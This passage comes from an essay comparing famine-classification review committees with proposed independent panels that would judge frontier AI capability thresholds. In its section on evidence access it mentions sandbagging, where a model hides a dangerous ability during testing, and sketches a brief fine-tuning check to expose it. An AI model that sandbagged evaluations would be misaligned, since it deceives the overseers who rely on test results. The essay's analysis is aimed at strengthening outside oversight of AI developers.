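Leaving these people out would reduce the total from 335 million to 291 million. A reader who compared that with a more complete count from an earlier year could mistake the missing data for a fall in hunger. This can happen even if nobody deliberately lowers an estimate. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when the committee leaves an area such as North Gaza unclassified.

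### The charge of exaggeration

Accusations of exaggeration are common too. Kathy Baylis, a co-author of the *Nature Food* study, told UC Santa Barbara that the IPC process "has been accused of exaggerating the number of hungry people". Lentz and colleagues quote experts on aid funding who found "deep suspicion among donors" that humanitarian organisations had inflated their figures for years. Israel has made a similar charge about the committee's work on Gaza.

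The committee often decides against a finding of famine, which it would rarely do if it were determined to find famines. In its South Sudan cases from February 2016 to May 2017 and its five reviews of Gaza up to August 2025, it found famine in only two of nine cases.

In June 2024, the Famine Review Committee rejected FEWS NET's finding of famine in northern Gaza. That decision is especially hard to explain if the committee wanted to exaggerate, because the finding would have confirmed its own projection from March.

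The same episode is also some of the best evidence for the critics, because the committee had forecast a famine that it could not then confirm. The committee's record of refusing to confirm famine shows that it does not automatically accept the worst reading of the evidence, but it does not prove that each famine finding was correct.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

AI companies face the same temptation when a result is close to a threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models up to mid-July, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level of its AI-research threshold.

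According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

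Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and that the company considered a value of 2 or more plausible. An IPC map similarly leaves out how close an area is to the next phase when it shows one with 19% of its people in crisis as Phase 2.

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's report and agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, though it thought the models might already have passed an early-warning threshold. The public version of the report understated how close the company was to that threshold. This matters more if progress continues to speed up, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent that over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

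METR's review of the previous report, from February 2026, had found a related weakness. It said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company that asks only whether a model can replace its researchers may correctly answer no even when the model has doubled the pace of their research.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responded to METR's November findings by agreeing with many of them. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," McCandlish wrote, as Brinsa reports. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster. This explains why Anthropic withheld the evidence, but not why the public report left out a sentence about uncertainty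 that would have given competitors very little.

The August report also contained a correction that made Anthropic look worse. The company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters for dangerous requests, which it had not noticed earlier. It then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The earlier rating had been too low because the company did not know about the gap.

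Anthropic deserves some credit for making this public. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders have no statement to compare with its private figures. Criticism therefore tends to fall on the more open companies, which gives the others another reason to stay quiet.

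### Reasons to overstate a model's dangers

AI companies can also gain from making a model sound dangerous. A model that could break into banks is obviously powerful, and a warning about it may bring publicity, customers and government attention. Sceptics made roughly this complaint about Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's review supported Anthropic on one of the model's two main hacking abilities but left the other uncertain.

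Journalists can add to the exaggeration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised METR's assessment by stating that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. METR's team was much less certain of the figure.

The audience also matters. Zinner notes that Anthropic told investors it had met its AI-research threshold a day after publishing a more reassuring system card about its newest model. A company about to sell shares can be sued for hiding a risk, so in a prospectus a miss may harm it more than a false alarm. The formula would then predict that the company warns investors earlier than other readers.

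Companies have also acted before they were sure. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against its use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a beginner cause severe harm.

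Anthropic was still taking this approach in 2026. In its August report, it treated a chemical and biological threshold as crossed, as a precaution, and used the more cautious of the possible ratings for misalignment, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

These decisions are evidence that companies don't always play down danger. They also fit the formula, because a false alarm would have done the companies fairly little harm. The safeguards of 2025 mainly blocked a narrow range of requests, and the companies could keep selling the models. Announcing that AI has doubled the pace of research is riskier for a company, because it can lead to outside reviews and demands for a pause.

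If this is right, the consequences of crossing a threshold affect how honestly a company will judge whether its model has crossed it. A threshold that automatically stopped a release would give the developer a strong reason to find that its model was just below the line. A less drastic first step, such as extra safeguards during further tests, would make it easier for the developer to admit that it cannot rule out a capability. But such limited safeguards may be too weak to reduce the danger.

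### Would a bunching test work for AI?

In principle, outsiders could look for the same pile-up in AI companies' decisions. If companies were understating their results, more models than expected would fall just below the thresholds.

The main difficulty is that AI companies may make too few decisions to distinguish a surplus just below a threshold from chance. If all twelve companies with safety frameworks judged four models a year in three areas each, they would make 144 decisions a year. If a tenth of those would normally fall just below a threshold, the expected number there would be about 14. A surplus as large as the IPC's would raise it to 21, but chance alone could produce anything from about 7 to 22.

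After three years, the expected number would be 43, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 56. A 46% surplus would bring the count to about 63, which would usually be noticeable. A single company making 12 decisions a year would need 36 years to collect the same amount of evidence.

Even three years is optimistic. Most AI thresholds contain no number, so nobody can say which models are just below them. Decisions about related models are not independent, because a company may use the same tests and staff for all of them. Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its first two risk reports. Mowshowitz expects laboratories to adjust thresholds when models cross them in ways that seem harmless. Some adjustments will be sensible, but each one interrupts the series of comparable decisions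 that a bunching test needs.

The other method in the *Nature Food* study is more promising. Lentz and colleagues compared analysts' conclusions with the evidence those analysts had, which can be informative even in a single case. METR did something similar when it compared Anthropic's public wording with the private figure of 1.97. Unlike looking for bunching, this method requires access to the company's internal evidence.

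A panel could also keep a list of corrections to past findings. The more useful corrections are changed ratings for the same model over the same period. A higher risk rating for a new model is not evidence that the company understated the risk of the last one, because new models are usually more capable. If a company's errors were equally likely in both directions, about half of its corrections should lower the risk rating. Ten corrections in a row in the same direction would happen by chance only about once in 500 times.

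So far, Anthropic's changed rating for chemical and biological weapons and METR's doubts about the July models both suggest more danger than the company first reported. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and people who review AI companies tend to search harder for hidden dangers than for exaggerated ones. The list would be a fair test only if reviewers checked alarming findings as thoroughly as reassuring ones.

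## What force an expert finding has

The importance of an error in a finding depends on what people do with the finding. Aid workers often hope that the word "famine" will force a response. In early 2023, Devex reported that many of them wanted a famine declaration in Somalia because they expected it to bring in money from donors.

A finding can have force in four ways: it can create a legal duty to act, it can determine what the IPC publishes, governments and agencies can accept it as true, and it can lead someone to act, for example by opening a border crossing. Famine findings create no legal duty, but they largely determine what the IPC publishes. Whether governments and agencies accept a finding, and whether anyone acts on it, varies a great deal from case to case. Governments that accept a finding do not always act on it.

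### Legal duty

The IPC only classifies food crises. According to Devex, the affected country's government and UN agencies typically decide together whether to declare a famine. The UN could technically do so alone, but in practice politicians have a lot of influence. Mark Lowcock, a former head of the UN's humanitarian work, claims that a famine declaration in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, was blocked, though others dispute this.

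Even a declaration does not oblige donors to pay or armies to stop fighting. The law of war does ban starving civilians, but it doesn't use the IPC's thresholds. Kulamadayil (2024), in *Global Starvation Governance and International Law*, explains that the law defines starvation by what the people in control do, such as destroying food and water supplies, driving people from their homes without providing for them, or blocking aid. An army that blocks aid can therefore break the law long before child malnutrition reaches 30%.

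Kulamadayil argues that the technical definition of famine has drawn attention away from this question of intent. The definition also depends on data that a warring party can prevent anyone from collecting. If courts treated a famine classification as the test for illegal starvation, an army could improve its legal position by keeping surveyors out.

A finding can still gain legal force indirectly, when a court uses it as evidence. In March 2024, in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, the International Court of Justice issued a binding order that Israel ensure aid could get into Gaza at scale. The court cited, as part of its evidence, the IPC's warning that famine was imminent in northern Gaza. This was the first time the IPC had featured in a decision by an international court, according to Kulamadayil.

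Three months later, the Famine Review Committee found that the evidence did not support a famine classification in the north. This finding did not make the court's order a mistake, because the judges were deciding on urgent measures to prevent harm, for which a serious risk is enough.

### Control over what the IPC publishes

The committee's findings have the most force inside the IPC, which will not publish a famine classification the committee has rejected. A harder test of that force is whether a government can stop a finding the committee supports.

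On 23 December 2024, the day before a new IPC report was due, Sudan's agriculture minister suspended the government's participation in the IPC system. The government had been leading the IPC's analysis group in the country. Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024) quotes the minister's letter, which accused the IPC of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity". The minister also objected that the IPC lacked recent malnutrition data, that the growing season had gone well, and that the IPC might be unable to collect data in areas held by the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting the army.

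The IPC published its report the next day anyway. *Sudan's worsening famine* (Mishra, 2024) reports that the committee had confirmed famine in at least five areas and that the IPC projected it in five more by May 2025. *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (JURIST, 2024) reports that the foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the description of famine and complained that the IPC should have consulted a government team first.

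The government was right that data were missing, but missing data can hide a famine as easily as exaggerate one. Its point about the harvest was weaker, because although the rains had been good, fighting had forced farmers to abandon their fields, and many displaced families had no access to what others grew. The government was also partly responsible for the missing data. A Reuters investigation found that it had obstructed the IPC's work earlier in 2024, delaying the finding on Zamzam camp by months.

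That obstruction was more effective than the protest in December. By walking out on the eve of publication, the government lost its place in the analysis but did not stop the IPC from publishing. The IPC was still publishing on Sudan nearly two years later (IPC, *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan*, 2026). A government is more likely to prevent a famine finding if it interferes early, while analysts are still collecting the evidence.

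Threats can get a finding withdrawn even after it is published. In Myanmar, representatives of the military government warned aid workers not to release data on hunger. The IPC then removed its assessment of the country from its website because it feared for the researchers' safety, according to Reuters. But it did not retract its Gaza finding when Israel demanded it.

### Acceptance by others

On the day of the Sudan report, FAO, WFP and UNICEF repeated the committee's findings in a joint release, *Food and nutrition crisis deepens across Sudan*. But all three belong to the IPC partnership, so their agreement adds little. Reliance on the IPC's work by a government that has attacked it elsewhere is more informative.

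In October 2026, the United States joined Britain, France, Germany and others in a statement on the danger of famine in Sudan "as warned by the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification", according to Reuters' *US, dozens of countries warn of Sudan famine risk, urge aid* (2026). The State Department released the text. Fourteen months earlier, the US government had called the IPC's report on Gaza part of a "false narrative".

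The Sudan finding could reasonably be trusted more than the Gaza one, because the Gaza report contained a disputed inference about deaths, while the Sudan statement concerned only a risk. But the US was also Israel's main military backer and had no comparable ally to protect in Sudan. Governments probably find it much harder to accept a finding that embarrasses them or an ally.

Sudan's government replied that there was no famine and that it regretted the politicisation of the humanitarian situation, according to Al-Shorouk's *الخرطوم* (2026), an Egyptian news report. The government was denying a claim its critics had not made, since the joint statement had warned of a risk of famine.

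Confusion over labels also weakens findings. Luca Russo of FAO, then chair of the IPC's steering committee, told Devex that donors had been slow to respond to the "famine likely" label in South Sudan. He wanted the IPC to say "famine" and add a caveat about the data. When the IPC projected famine in Somalia, many people assumed the government was resisting a declaration, although the real problem was a lack of data. A label such as "not ruled out" for an AI model could similarly be misread as an accusation or an all-clear.

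Russo was just as worried about using the word "famine" too freely, because after a mistaken declaration "people will not listen next time". Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET added that using the word draws resources to one area partly from others. These are good reasons to use the label carefully, but not to delay help.

### Action, and how late it comes

Somalia's famine killed roughly 260,000 people, and half of them had already died when it was declared in July 2011, according to studies cited by Devex. Any response to the declaration would have come too late for those 130,000 or so people.

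Arif Husain, WFP's chief economist, concluded that the IPC needs a method for war zones that takes hours rather than weeks. Emily Farr of Oxfam argued that donors should step in sooner, and did not blame the timing of the classification.

Farr's remedy of responding to Phases 3 and 4 could save much more time than a faster review. Cutting a three-week review to one day would bring a finding forward by less than three weeks. Roy pointed out that countries can spend months or years in Phases 3 and 4 without enough help, so donors who responded to those phases could start far sooner. They would also reach more people. In the Sudan report of December 2024, 8.1 million people were in Phase 4 and 638,000 in Phase 5. A faster review would still help where a siege causes conditions to collapse within weeks.

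The response can be weak even after a famine finding. The IPC published its first finding on Sudan, for Zamzam, in August 2024. By December the number of areas in famine had grown from one to at least five. Some of that increase may reflect better data, because the committee had already suspected similar conditions in other camps near Zamzam. But Mercy Corps' *Joint Statement on Famine in Sudan* (2024), issued by aid groups in Sudan, also blamed the world's response, and its title refers to "deadly delays". UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN was increasing its food aid, but that fighting and restrictions on movement were putting the work at risk.

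The October 2026 statement shows that accepting a finding does not always lead to action. Britain and 31 partners asked the warring parties to let aid cross the front lines and the borders, allow flights into Darfur, speed up visas and drop extra permits and taxes, according to allAfrica's *Famine Risk Is Rising in Sudan As 19.5 Million Face Acute Hunger* (2026). They also asked the international community for more funding, although the signatories included several of the largest donors. The IPC reported that month that aid operations faced major funding shortfalls. Nobody involved needed more persuading that the situation was serious. The signatories had money, but the armies controlled the roads and had their own reasons for blocking them.

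### The cycle in Gaza

Gaza is the best case for the view that findings change behaviour. In December 2025, the committee described a recurring pattern there. Restrictions on supplies led to more hunger, disease and malnutrition. After the IPC issued an alert or an analysis, more supplies usually came in, and malnutrition fell slightly, away from the famine thresholds. A few months later the restrictions returned, malnutrition rose, and the IPC issued another warning.

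The extra supplies came after the alerts, but that does not prove the alerts caused them. The IPC issues an alert when conditions are very bad, which is also when journalists, diplomats and aid agencies are pressing hardest, so supplies might have increased anyway. Anything measured at its worst also tends to look better soon afterwards, whatever anyone does. If the alerts did cause the increase, they had considerable force for documents that nobody had to obey.

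A researcher could try to separate these explanations by comparing daily supply records with the dates of the alerts and with the other pressures on Israel at the time. Records of what Israeli officials discussed before each change would be better evidence. Without such evidence, the fairest conclusion is that the alerts probably contributed.

The later drop in supplies is easier to interpret than the initial rise. An alert attracts attention for a while, but nothing obliges anyone to keep supplies at the higher level once that attention fades. The committee cannot fine a party that reverses course or require it to explain itself. It can only wait for conditions to worsen and warn again. A finding with a fixed follow-up date would at least make a reversal harder to miss.

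### Why a warning that works can look wrong

The same cycle makes the IPC's forecasts look poor. The committee answers that a warning has worked if it prevents the famine, which is right in principle. The usual way of scoring forecasts fails here because it counts a prevented famine as a forecasting error.

Suppose the IPC projects famine in 20 places and each really does have a 70% chance of famine if nothing changes. Aid reaches ten of them and cuts the chance there to 10%. The expected results are:

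| | Places | Chance of famine | Expected famines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra aid | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Extra aid | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| All | 20 | | 8 |

The IPC's forecasts were exactly right, and the warnings that led to aid prevented about six famines. A critic would still see famine in only 8 of the 20 places, or 40%, and accuse the IPC of exaggerating.

Looking only at the places without extra aid gives the correct 70%, but only if the two groups were alike before the aid arrived. Real donors may send aid to the places in greatest danger or to those easiest to reach, and either choice would distort the comparison.

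The IPC would do better to publish two forecasts, one for supplies staying as they are and another for supplies rising by a stated amount. Anyone could then check the forecast whose condition came true. This would suit Gaza particularly well. The committee notes that its projections there depended mainly on the fighting and the flow of supplies, which, unlike a drought, the warring parties largely control. Publishing both would also stop the IPC from claiming every missed projection as a success.

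A finding about an AI model's abilities is easier to check later than a famine projection. If a developer blocks requests for help with cyber attacks, the model usually keeps the underlying ability, so evaluators can test it again with the safeguards off, even if no attacks followed the warning. A forecast of actual attacks has the same problem as a famine projection, because nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without the safeguards.

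### What follows from an AI finding

Under the companies' own frameworks, crossing a threshold has consequences. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, requires safeguards before a model with High capability can be released, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. But at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's leaders make the final decision, and each company can rewrite its framework.

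A company would find it harder to change limits it shared with other companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Somebody would still need to decide when a model had reached a limit, and if each laboratory judged its own models, the conflict of interest would remain.

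California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, makes companies' published promises enforceable. A company that develops the largest models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and describe how far it involved outside evaluators, though the law does not require it to involve any.

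SB 53 could still give an outside panel's findings some legal force. If a company wrote in its framework that it would not release a model against a panel's finding, ignoring the panel could break the law. The company could avoid this by changing the framework first, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the rule covers, so the embarrassment might matter more than the fine.

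**The EU code of practice.** The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, report to the European AI Office and, in most cases, have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Each company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can question that decision.

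The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules. The experts do not have to wait for the developer to report a problem, which is an advantage over most company reviews.

After an alert, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict it or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could be fined €600 million. The Commission does not have to use these powers, so the panel's alert, like an IPC alert, formally draws attention to a danger and leaves the decision to somebody else. But the panel's alert goes to an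 authority that can compel the company to act, whereas the IPC often has to address its warnings to the people blocking the aid.

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

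No famine finding has had an effect as direct as that withdrawal. But there is no public sign that outside experts helped make the decision, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The famine committee, by contrast, explains its findings at length but cannot make anyone act on them.

None of these arrangements gives outside experts the final decision.

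| Arrangement | Who decides | What outside experts can do | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company's leaders | Test models and give opinions, mostly by invitation | Safeguards or a delayed release |
| California's SB 53 | The company, with the state's attorney general enforcing its promises | Only what the company invites them to do, which it must disclose | Up to $1 million per violation |
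| EU code of practice | The company, under the AI Office's supervision | Evaluate models in most cases | Changes to safeguards or release plans |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Send a formal alert on their own initiative | Restriction, withdrawal or fines |
| US export controls, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | No published role | Withdrawal within days |

### The panel in the Microsoft agreement

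Outside experts briefly had a real decision to make about AI, in a commercial contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had long depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the companies had also privately agreed on a very different test, under which AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could apply that test without any knowledge of AI.

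In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that confirmation or 2030, whichever came first. It would also keep certain exclusive rights until AGI.

The AGI panel would have decided something rather than only advised, because its answer would have changed what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other. But it could answer only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The famine committee can begin work because a partner agency is worried, even if the national analysts have found nothing. Nobody could start the AGI panel's work that way, so OpenAI could have kept it idle for years by making no declaration.

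That design made sense for its purpose, because OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI and the panel protected Microsoft from a premature claim. But a developer usually gains more from not finding a dangerous capability, so a panel that had to wait for the developer to declare one would be useless in the cases that matter most, where the developer declares nothing.

The panel seems to have lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the process for determining AGI was unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could now offer all its services through any cloud provider (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI's announcement did not mention the panel. Willison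 took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did The Verge (Field, 2026, *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*).

OpenAI and Microsoft had a reasonable commercial motive for dropping the panel, since fixed payments are easier to plan around than a verdict on a disputed concept. But force that comes only from a contract is fragile. The contract bound the companies only while at least one of them wanted to keep the panel, and nobody else had a right to object when they dropped it. A developer and its evaluator could end a safety panel in the same way if it depended only on a contract between them, perhaps just before a finding that would have damaged both.

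## Could a similar panel judge AI capabilities?

The AGI panel existed only as long as OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted it. A panel on dangerous capabilities would need firmer ground, and the case for one rests on four claims:

1. Someone can word the thresholds so that outsiders can apply them.
2. Experts can get the evidence that settles the question.
3. Rules can protect those experts from the people their finding would hurt.
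4. Companies will behave differently because of the finding.

The panel needs all four claims to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The real odds could be better, because one good law could secure access, independence and force together.

### Can outsiders apply the thresholds?

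Tests may stop being useful before anyone can agree on cut-offs. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in early 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". The blog post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by putting an upper limit on the risk. Once a model solves nearly every problem in a test, its score shows only that it is at least that good, so the test cannot establish that limit.

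The companies have not made a panel's job easier, because their safety frameworks poorly define how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks below 25% on this.

The best approach is to define thresholds by outcomes and treat the tests as replaceable. A threshold such as "takes over a defended network in at least 20% of attempts" stays meaningful after any particular benchmark has become too easy. The IPC does something similar when it accepts arm measurements in place of weight and height. The Gaza dispute shows, however, that a new test needs its own cut-off, agreed before a contested case comes up.

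Cotra, an outsider, judged from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had crossed its AI-research threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had. Cotra and the company relied on different evidence, but the threshold's wording was at least precise enough for an outsider to give a definite answer.

The claim therefore looks fairly sound for AI research and cyberattacks. It is weaker for biology, where nobody can safely check how well harmless test tasks stand in for dangerous ones.

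### Can experts get the evidence?

The developer owns both the model and nearly all the data about it. The model might also hide a dangerous ability during tests, which is known as "sandbagging". Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging among the things that make AI risk harder to manage than older industrial risks.

But an AI panel has one large advantage over the famine committee. An army can gain by keeping surveyors out. The rules for AI could keep a model unreleased until experts have examined it and reached a finding, so a developer that withheld evidence would only hurt itself.

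The hold would also have to cover new uses inside the company. Otherwise a developer could use the model for its own research while the panel waited for the files.

Companies may also grant more access than METR has had so far. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as how much of the company's research is done by AI. This access would be enough for most reviews, but it is one company's plan and could change.

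Access does not fully solve sandbagging. A panel could ask the developer to briefly train a copy of the model on tasks like those in the test. A big jump in the score after so little training would suggest that the model had the ability all along. If the score did not jump, that would be only mildly reassuring.

### Can the experts be independent?

Almost everyone who understands these models well has worked for an AI developer, hopes to work for one, or owns shares in one. A strict rule against such ties might leave the panel with no competent members.

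The panel needs fewer people than this suggests. Suppose twelve companies make 144 threshold decisions a year, as in the earlier example, and one in ten goes to review. That is about 14 reviews with five seats each, or 70 seats. If each member sits on three reviews a year, about 23 people can fill them. If a third of the pool has to stand aside from each case because of ties to the company or a rival, the pool needs about 35 people.

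Only two of the five members need to know how a model works inside. The others could be a specialist in the danger at issue, a statistician, and someone who has investigated failures in another industry, such as aviation. Statisticians who own no shares in AI companies are much easier to find than AI researchers who own none.

Members would have to sell any shares in AI developers and could not work for one in the two years before or after serving. A levy on all the large developers would pay the members' fees, whatever the panel found. The two-year ban could cost an AI researcher a lot of money, so the panel would have to pay well or accept that most members would come from universities and government.

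Some ties would remain. But the company's own executives currently decide, and five experts with a few declared conflicts are clearly more independent than they are.

### Will companies act on a finding?

A company that obeys the panel may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI itself makes this argument for shared rules. According to Constantin, it says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

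The companies' frameworks also give them a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to competitors, so they could all lower their standards together.

To fix this, a panel needs to cover all the large developers on the same terms, so that a developer that gains from a rival's hold is subject to holds too. It also needs some legal backing, because persuasion will not be enough. That backing could build on existing laws in California and the EU. A modest first consequence, such as a short hold followed by stronger safeguards, would also help.

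This is still the weakest of the four claims. Without legal backing, a panel could do little more than give customers, insurers and governments a clear verdict that did not come from the company. The famine committee works under roughly the same limits, with mixed results.

### What the panel would look like

| Feature | Rule for the AI panel | Compared with the famine committee |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer, a government institute, an evaluator that has tested the model, or a member of the developer's staff can ask for a review. The chair answers within three days and gives reasons. | Mostly copied, since IPC partners can ask for a review. The staff route is new, because outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists. |
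| Preparation team | Five people check the evidence and fill in a matrix within about a week. | Copied, but nobody may serve whose organisation produced the evidence. |
| Members | Five from a pool of about 35, for terms of four years. The pool elects the chair. | Changed. The IPC's secretariat chooses the members and chairs the reviews. |
| Evidence | Raw results, full transcripts and the exact version of the model. The panel can order new tests. | Access to raw data is copied. The power to order tests is new, because a model is available for testing in a way that a besieged town is not. |
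| Deadline | 21 days, with one extension of up to 14 days. | The committee's usual two to three weeks becomes a fixed limit, so that nobody can win by stalling. |
| Publication | A public report with any dissent, and a confidential annex. | The report is copied. Publishing dissent is new. |
| Effect | Release and new internal uses wait until the panel publishes. | New. The famine committee has nothing to hold back. |

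Letting outsiders trigger a review could invite abuse, for instance by an evaluator with a grudge. Anyone requesting a review should therefore have to provide some evidence that at least one outcome is near its cut-off. This requirement is easy to meet, as it is for famine reviews.

The panel would choose among five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Reached, solid evidence | Tests show every outcome past its cut-off |
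| Reached, reasonable evidence | Tests show all outcomes but one, and the panel infers the last |
| Not ruled out | The evidence supports neither a positive finding nor an all-clear |
| Cannot be determined | The panel lacks usable evidence on two or more outcomes |
| Not reached | The evidence rules out at least one required outcome, until a stated expiry date |

The first two are the IPC's grades. "Cannot be determined" resembles the committee's decision to leave an area unclassified, but the panel would have to give the reason, such as "access refused", "no valid test exists" or "out of time", and the hold would continue. Without these changes, an AI company would have a strong incentive to present a missing verdict as good news.

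However, the hold should not be endless. If no valid test exists, the developer cannot supply one by cooperating, so the panel could allow the model's release with the safeguards it would need if it had reached the threshold, and set a date to reassess it. If the developer has refused access, the hold should last until it grants access.

### Findings that could help attackers

A full account of how a model broke into a network would help anyone who wanted to do the same. The public report would therefore contain only the cut-offs, the number of attempts, the success rates and the panel's reasoning. The annex, which only the panel, the developer and a government security agency would read, would contain the instructions testers gave the model, the flaws it used and the points where the defences failed.

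The panel would decide what goes in the annex. Anthropic had that power in METR's reviews, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. The panel should have the same right, and it should list each withheld item by type.

Thieves could learn from even a bare verdict which model is worth stealing. The developer should get a few days' notice so that it can tighten security, and the panel could briefly delay publication if the model had found serious flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Publishing a death rate does not help anyone cause a famine, so famine reviewers do not face this trade-off.

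### An invented review from start to finish

A panel might review Heron, the fictional model from the earlier example. Heron had clearly passed two of its three cyber cut-offs, but nobody had tested it against a network with live defenders.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | The developer decides that Heron is below the threshold, because no test shows it beating live defenders. It plans to release Heron on 5 April. |
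| 1 March | The government evaluator asks for a review. The chair accepts the same day and the hold begins. |
| 2–8 March | The preparation team finds that some tests used a January version of Heron. It has them repeated on the release version, which scores slightly higher, and fills in the matrix. |
| 9 March | The five members receive everything. One has just advised a rival developer, and a reserve takes that seat. |
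| 10–16 March | The panel orders a test against live defenders. Heron takes over the network in 4 of 12 attempts. |
| 17–18 March | The developer corrects two errors of fact and asks to move nine passages to the annex. The panel agrees to six. |
| 19 March | The panel votes four to one for "reached, reasonable evidence" and tells the developer. |
| 22 March | The panel publishes its report, 21 days after the request. |

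Four successes in twelve is 33%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 61%, a range that includes the 20% cut-off. The four members in the majority also rely on the earlier simulation, so they are still partly inferring the last outcome and choose the lower grade. The fifth member thinks twelve attempts are too few and would have said "not ruled out", and readers can see both opinions.

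The panel asks for 40 attempts by 21 June. If Heron succeeds in 14 of them (35%), the plausible range narrows to about 22% to 50%. That range is above the cut-off, so the panel can raise its verdict to solid evidence.

Suppose Heron had failed all twelve times. A model with a true success rate of 20% would do that about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). Many statisticians would want that figure below 5% before ruling out a 20% success rate, and that would take fourteen failures without a success. So the panel's finding after twelve failures would still have been "not ruled out", and the sensible response would have been to use the extension to run more attempts.

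In this version, the review doesn't delay the release. The developer can release Heron to vetted security teams on 5 April, as planned, with stronger safeguards. If the request had arrived on 1 April, the same review would have delayed the release by 17 days.

### Is three weeks fast enough?

At the doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can do grows by a factor of

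2^(21 ÷ 110) ≈ 1.14

during a 21-day review. The best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to 31-hour tasks while the panel worked. Over the eleven weeks of METR's review at Anthropic, the growth would be about 63%, to 44 hours. Over a six-month trial with beginners, task length would more than triple.

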